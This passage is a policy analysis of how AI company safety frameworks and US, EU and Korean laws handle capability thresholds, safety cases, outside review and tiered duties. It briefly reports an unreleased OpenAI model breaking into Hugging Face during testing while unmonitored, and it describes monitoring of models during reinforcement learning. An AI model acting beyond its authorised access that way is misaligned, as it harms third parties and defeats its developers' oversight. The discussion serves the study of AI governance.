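Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Its commitments to delay take effect only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that every competitor is careful. Under version 2.2, by contrast, an unclear test result counted against Anthropic, although that rule concerned its own model rather than its rivals. A duty to make an argument is much weaker when it starts only after a company has obtained non-public information about its competitors.

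Competitors' behavior already mattered under the older versions of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund trace this to an escape clause in the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could relax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if it has a clear lead or if others do the same.

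### Who approves and what the public sees

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then send it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors, so the extra approval is a real check on commercial pressure. But the check depends on how "major role" is interpreted. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, and so may decide whether a report needs approval from anyone besides the officer and the chief executive.

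Anthropic must discuss in each Risk Report, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard for a threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes a redacted version that acknowledges each redaction, and at least 200 employees receive the full text.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) does this for part of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right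 to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. The policy does not require the reviewer's agreement before a release.

### A weaker promise or a more honest one

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. Their main worry was the loss of the commitment to pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while pausing would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic judged the risk unacceptably high but defended deployment anyway would not provoke the same reaction.

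They also expected that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised more itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

However, Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or nominally kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise, explain why, and publish more. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and the new reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite,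 argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause much better than it explains why Anthropic dropped the affirmative case. A company that pauses can lose its position to competitors. Writing an argument takes staff time, and a company can do it whatever its competitors do. But the old affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. If it had not, no honest document could have met the requirement, and Anthropic would have had to stop. Risk Reports must still discuss whether Anthropic meets the recommended standard, but they no longer have to conclude that it does.

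Later events do not fully support either reading. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that developers needed to slow down enough to steer safely. He also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic therefore held back its models without having made a firm promise to pause. Version 3.4 allows for such precautions outside the situations it lists, but the company can end a discretionary pause whenever it chooses.

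### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each hazard it tracks. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. For hacking, OpenAI reserves the Critical level for models, such as Astra, that can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with little human direction.

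OpenAI requires safeguards at both levels, and its closest equivalent to a safety argument is a pair of internal reports. A Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report explains how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and can recommend anything from approval to further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI promises to reassess the safeguards if new evidence emerges, and has said it will publish its findings with each frontier release.

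OpenAI also has a commitment that depends on competitors. It may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This resembles Anthropic's older design, in which the company starts from a strong requirement and needs a reason to weaken it. OpenAI's obligations are therefore clear as long as it doesn't invoke the clause.

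OpenAI's framework is unlikely to last in its current form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

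OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring samples every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Staff can apply this trigger more easily than one based on whether a new model can open up "unprecedented" routes to harm, but a comparison with Sol does not show how dangerous either model is.

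In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize its new practices. Its early guidelines for safety cases in training cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI doubts that these safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

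OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and says that it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

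### Google DeepMind's safety case review

Google DeepMind comes closest to the two-part design. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. One is reached when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add expected harm on a severe scale. Another is reached when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

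When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before external launch. The safety case is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model becomes generally available. In 2025 the company extended the review to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for advanced AI research, because such models could do harm without being released.

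Under the extension, a model that reached only the weapons level would need a safety case before launch but not before Google's own staff used it widely. That is defensible if staff are much less likely than the public to misuse the model, but a thief could still take its weights, so Google has to rely on its separate security measures. The framework also does not commit Google to publishing the safety case, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the governance body is.

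| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | April 2025 version, under revision | September 2025 version |
| Duty at the threshold | Planned measures and a risk assessment; a strong argument if clearly in the lead | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | A safety case |
| Use inside the company | Risk Reports cover internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports | Safeguards during development at Critical | A safety case for large-scale use at the AI research levels |
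| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with Board and Trust in some cases | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | A corporate governance body |
| Published result | Risk Report with redactions | Findings with each frontier release | No promise to publish the safety case |

### How the other frameworks compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies: the three above and those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The recurring elements are capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards for deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Developers typically plan to test their models during training and both before and after deployment, and they expect to update their policies as they learn more. METR found much less on accountability in the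 early policies, in which developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

Most of these companies' policies require a decision when a threshold is crossed, but not a structured argument. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical" until it had reduced the risk. Under Microsoft's framework of the same year, the company would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. On paper, these commitments are firmer than Anthropic's current policy. But each company still decides whether the risk is too high, and without a required argument, an outsider would find it hard to see how it concluded that the risk was acceptable.

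*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another but would still fall far short of the standard. Almost all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

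These scores measure what companies wrote in their policies, not how well they follow them. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which removed commitments but added reports and outside review. Rescoring the policy could raise or lower its overall percentage, depending on how the scorer weighted those changes. The missing numerical limits matter most for the safety argument, because a reviewer would use them to decide when to reject it.

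## What do laws and bills require when a threshold is crossed?

Current laws use training compute as their main trigger but differ in what a developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. In the European Union, a developer that follows the official code of practice must explain to a regulator why a model's risks are acceptable. California, New York and Illinois require a published safety policy and summaries of risk assessments, but they don't require developers to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. South Korea requires developers to manage risks and report to a ministry on how they did so.

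| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Recipient | Does anyone outside judge the result? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, with its Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Assess and reduce serious risks; under the Code, justify accepting what remains | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office can, but a release does not need its approval | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
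| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public; a state emergency office for internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Same as California | Much the same as California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
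| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | The public; the state emergency agency for internal use | An auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** (in force since January 2026) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | Assess and reduce risks; prepare for safety incidents | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry can order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |

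### The European model report

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts this power among the main differences between the Act and American state laws.

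The Act requires the developer of a model above the threshold to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The requirement to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and is not explicit in the Act. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way.

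A developer that follows the Code's chapter on safety and security goes through these steps:

1. In its framework, it defines measurable tiers of risk and states which tiers it will accept. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model, estimates each risk and compares the result with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for error.
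3. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, a model report. The report must justify the finding, describe the safety margins and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains the test results and any reports by outside evaluators.

The model report comes closer to a safety case than anything in the other laws, because it has all four components that Buhl and colleagues listed. The acceptance tiers are the objectives, the justification is the argument, the test results are the evidence, and the stated conditions are the scope. But the Code does not require the developer to break its justification into sub-claims and tie evidence to each, so a weak step may be harder to find.

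The developer also writes its own acceptance tiers, so a company with lax tiers could submit a sound argument for a risky release. The AI Office can object because it has the developer's reasoning and the Commission can demand more information, run its own tests on the model, require further safeguards, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission has also been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Under the company policies, no outsider can overrule the developer's release decision.

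### What the three states require

The American state laws follow a template set by California's SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) describes that law's measures as "evidence-generating" because they are meant to show policymakers what developers are doing. All three laws aim at catastrophic risk and define it almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading control.

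Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, crossing the compute threshold has little effect unless the developer is also large. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore release a highly capable model in New York without publishing any assessment of its risks.

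A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten topics, and several of them resemble the two-part design. The company has to explain how it:

- defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether a model has them;
- applies mitigations based on the results;
- reviews whether the mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

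The state uses compute to determine which developers the law covers, and lets those developers choose their own capability thresholds. They must also describe how they review their mitigations, but no provision requires the mitigations to be adequate. A developer could find that a model poses a substantial catastrophic risk, publish a truthful summary of that finding, and still release the model if its own framework allowed it.

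A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contact people, but contains nothing about the safety of its models.

Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. New York officials may therefore first see the report on the day of release. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months. California has a similar rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports one in Illinois.

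The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published a below-threshold determination it knew to be wrong would break the law. New York exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake based on reasonable tests would therefore not violate New York's prohibition, even if the tests greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

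Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to do so. The law sets standards for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. They improve the checks on whether companies do what they have promised. But the law does not require the risk to be acceptable, so a finding of full compliance does not show that it is.

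### Stronger duties that lawmakers dropped

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, it would also have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, and the ability to shut a model down completely, with large penalties tied to the cost of computation.

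Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lawfare reports that he shared its goal but objected to a blanket restriction on all uses of frontier AI, which he thought did not fit the pace of the technology. Newsom then convened an expert group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the newer bill "very light-touch". According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

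New York weakened its RAISE Act after the governor signed it. The version signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. It also required them to publish a protocol for each model, with enough detail about the tests for others to repeat them. An amendment that became law in March 2026 replaced the whole text. It removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

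The prohibition on unreasonable risk would not have required the developer to write a safety case, and a court might have examined whether the risk was unreasonable only after something went wrong. Still, a careful company would have wanted a written argument ready for its defence. The prohibition would also have given officials a standard for rejecting that argument. None of the three state laws now contains such a standard.

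Lawmakers do not always remove the stricter provisions. The Illinois bill kept its audit requirement and passed the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. CSIS notes that a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would also require outside audits but was not close to approval in mid-2026, while a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

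### Enforcing a company's own promises

The most important effect of the state laws on safety arguments may be indirect, through enforcement of developers' own commitments. New York can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If Google DeepMind's published framework for New York includes its promise to review a safety case before launch, the state could enforce that promise. Anthropic's recommendation that every developer make a strong argument would create no enforceable duty unless Anthropic turned it into a commitment.

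This rule gives companies an incentive to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also put its more ambitious promises in a different document. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, so a state may find it harder to enforce safeguards described only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

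In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that federal agencies should have the power to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from the best industry practice, and to hold companies to them. A company could then no longer lower the standard by rewriting its own policy.

Two research institutes assessed the state laws in the autumn of 2026, and both broadly supported starting with transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good reason not to write a fixed list of safeguards into law, but a weaker reason not to require a safety argument, since the developer would choose its own safeguards and only have to show that they were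 sufficient.

The Carnegie Endowment's assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they report. Ziosi and colleagues call this a critical first step, but they think California also needs better capacity for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might fully automate AI research.

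California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so checking is the weaker half of this arrangement there. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may file their quarterly summaries as a formality, even when nothing has changed, unless the state's emergency office analyzes and shares what it learns. Reason generally favors light regulation, so it isn't raising this concern because it wants a stricter law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether disclosure makes companies more careful.

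### Federal bills and proposals

The federal government has considered requiring proof of safety but has not done so. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a possible order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order issued in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models. Later that month, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. It did not need a statutory threshold or a safety argument to do this.

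The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. As described by Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, it would:

- apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, a figure that officials could change by rule;
- require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering risk thresholds, risk assessment, security and deployment decisions;
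- require developers to report safety incidents;
- require the very largest developers to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their governance, monitoring and mitigations on a continuing basis.

The federal bill would extend the state template to the whole country and add outside reviews that are more frequent than the Illinois audit. Because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, it could in principle require every framework to include a safety argument. According to Restrepo, the bill itself would not require one. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

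Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would work as follows:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them if this does not compromise their independence.
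2. An evaluator who finds that a model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC.
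4. The judge decides whether to stop the release.

No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft gives outsiders more power over a release than any of the state laws do, and requiring a court ruling protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But this requirement also reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, because a developer may release its model until the government convinces a judge that the model is dangerous. That could be difficult to prove for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

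Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a somewhat different test in June. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A developer could fail that test by not showing that its model was safe enough, even if no one proved that the model would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft bill, that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

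Amodei's principles of November 2026 go beyond the draft in other ways. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes them:

- **Risk assessment:** a developer assesses the risk each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. It discloses serious incidents and gives the most sensitive information to evaluators or regulators.
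- **Testing:** government agencies, or third parties they license, must test frontier models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get roughly the same access as employees to each company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit:** rules prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
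- **Pacing:** the law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases if they posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, whereas the draft bill gives them to a judge. An agency with this power would need a standard for acceptable risk and would probably ask developers to argue that they met it, although a risk assessment does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The state laws and the published accounts of these federal proposals do not include a "safety case" by name among the developer's duties.

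### Training compute as a legal trigger

Nearly all these instruments start from the number of operations used to train a model. The standard defence, from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that training compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can verify it. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold also mostly spares small companies and universities. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as a first filter, with other measures determining which safeguards a model needs.

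Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a few years before, and developers can make a model more capable with techniques that add little to its training compute. Hooker recommended that any compute threshold change over time and be used alongside other measures of risk.

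Both papers reject compute as a direct measure of danger, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether a rough filter is still worth having. That depends partly on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, and this number grows as algorithms improve. Suppose a model now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

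A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects cheaper computation and continued investment to bring more developers under SB 53. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have crossed 10²⁶. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 feared it would cover routine development while missing smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous.

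Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a regulator to read a detailed argument about each. But a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor trains a larger one. Under a relative threshold, a developer could eventually avoid the duty for a model with abilities that would have triggered it a few years earlier.

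Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which operations the law counts. New York includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, which closes an obvious gap, since developers now put a lot of computation into these stages. It does not include computation used when the model is running. Anterola and colleagues found with the simulated corporate network that giving a model more computation at that stage can greatly improve its performance without changing its training total.

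Laws and bills differ in how their thresholds can be updated. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and designate individual models below it, and the FRONTIER Act would let US officials adjust its threshold by rule. California's process is slower because its Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), legislators removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general update the definitions.

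The right trigger also depends on how demanding the duty is. If a developer only has to publish its policy and summarize tests that it already runs, including some harmless models adds little work, and a simple compute threshold is good enough. A full safety argument takes much more work to write and review. A law that required one would therefore do better to use compute to decide which models the developer must test, and the test results to decide which models need the argument.

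## Should there be one trigger or a ladder of tiers?

A rule that uses compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which ones need a safety argument, already has two steps, and a policy can add more. Under a single trigger, a developer must make the full safety argument for models above one threshold and has no special duties for models below it. A ladder requires stronger safeguards, and stronger evidence that they work, at each higher level of capability.

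A single trigger is simpler but hard to place. If the threshold is low, developers of fairly harmless models have to write full safety cases. If it is high, a model just below it may be quite dangerous and still not require one. A ladder eases this problem, but somebody has to define each level, decide what it requires, and build tests that distinguish it from the next, preferably before any model reaches it.

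### Tiers for chemical sites and safety equipment

The European Union's Seveso directive sorts industrial sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances that are or could be present. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations use the same two tiers.

Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents, and take all necessary measures to prevent them. Only upper-tier operators must submit a safety report demonstrating that they have identified the major hazards and taken those measures. They review the report at least every five years. The authorities examine it and must stop a site from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient.

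The directive also has a rule for sites that hold several substances. The operator divides each quantity by that substance's upper-tier limit and adds the results for substances with the same type of hazard. If the total is at least 1, the site is in the upper tier. For example, a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (limit 25) and 100 tonnes of ammonia (limit 200) is below both limits, but it is in the upper tier because 15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1.

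An inspector can check this sum against tank sizes and delivery records. The operator also knows the site's tier before building anything, because a site moves up a tier only when someone decides to store more. But tonnage is a rough measure of danger, and a site in the right tier can have an inadequate safety report. The Buncefield oil depot in England was an upper-tier site when it exploded in 2005, and neither its operators nor the regulators had expected an explosion of that severity.

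The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has a ladder of a different kind. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) grade how reliable a safeguard must be, not how dangerous the plant is. For a safeguard that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the bands are:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the safeguard is needed |
|---|---|
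| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without a shut-off system, and the company will tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, so it must meet SIL 2. Higher levels also require more rigorous development and a more independent assessor. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organization.

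Engineers can use these bands because manufacturers have failure records for large numbers of nearly identical valves and sensors. Without such records, a company would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and about 30,000 for less than once in 10,000. Software does not wear out at a measurable rate, so the standard relies mostly on how carefully engineers developed the software.

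AI developers have no measure that tracks danger as directly as tonnes of chlorine do, and no failure records like those for valves. They can count the computing operations used to train a model, but that count is only loosely related to what the model can do.

### The rise and fall of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, introduced a ladder called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms:

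- **ASL-1:** systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2:** models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet of much practical use. Anthropic put its models of the time here.
- **ASL-3:** models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that have some ability to act autonomously.
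- **ASL-4 and above:** not yet defined, because they were too far from existing systems.

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This was a sensible compromise, since rules written years ahead might have addressed the wrong danger, and the promise still set a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to describe models. A model could therefore need stronger security for its weights without needing stronger filters against misuse.

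Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Williams and Freund found that it had committed to standards for the next level, ASL-4, but never clearly defined them or explained in any detail how it would meet them. The security part had the clearest target, protection against theft by states, which turned out to be very expensive. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the escalating levels and specified safeguards only for the next level of capability. Anthropic now considered it "overly rigid" to specify them further ahead.

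That criticism applies more to a fixed list of safeguards than to a ladder that sets what a developer must show at each level and leaves the method open. The arguments Anthropic recommends for known and for new chemical and biological weapons still form roughly two such levels, but its own commitments increase much less from the first to the second. Anthropic has therefore kept part of the ladder as advice to the industry but dropped most of it from its own commitments.

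### How OpenAI came to rate a model Critical

OpenAI shortened its ladder from four grades in its 2023 framework to two, High and Critical, in the April 2025 version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written at the time, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The framework specified when safeguards had to be in place, but not what they would be.

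The framework places a model at the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit new flaws in many hardened critical systems. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had about six months between its first High model for hacking and its first sign of a Critical one:

- **February 2026:** OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for hacking.
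- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests on Astra and assessments by experts, the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls.
- **1 September:** OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.
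- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for the rating was strong but uneven. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but may have benefited from seeing old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test with 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During these tests Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

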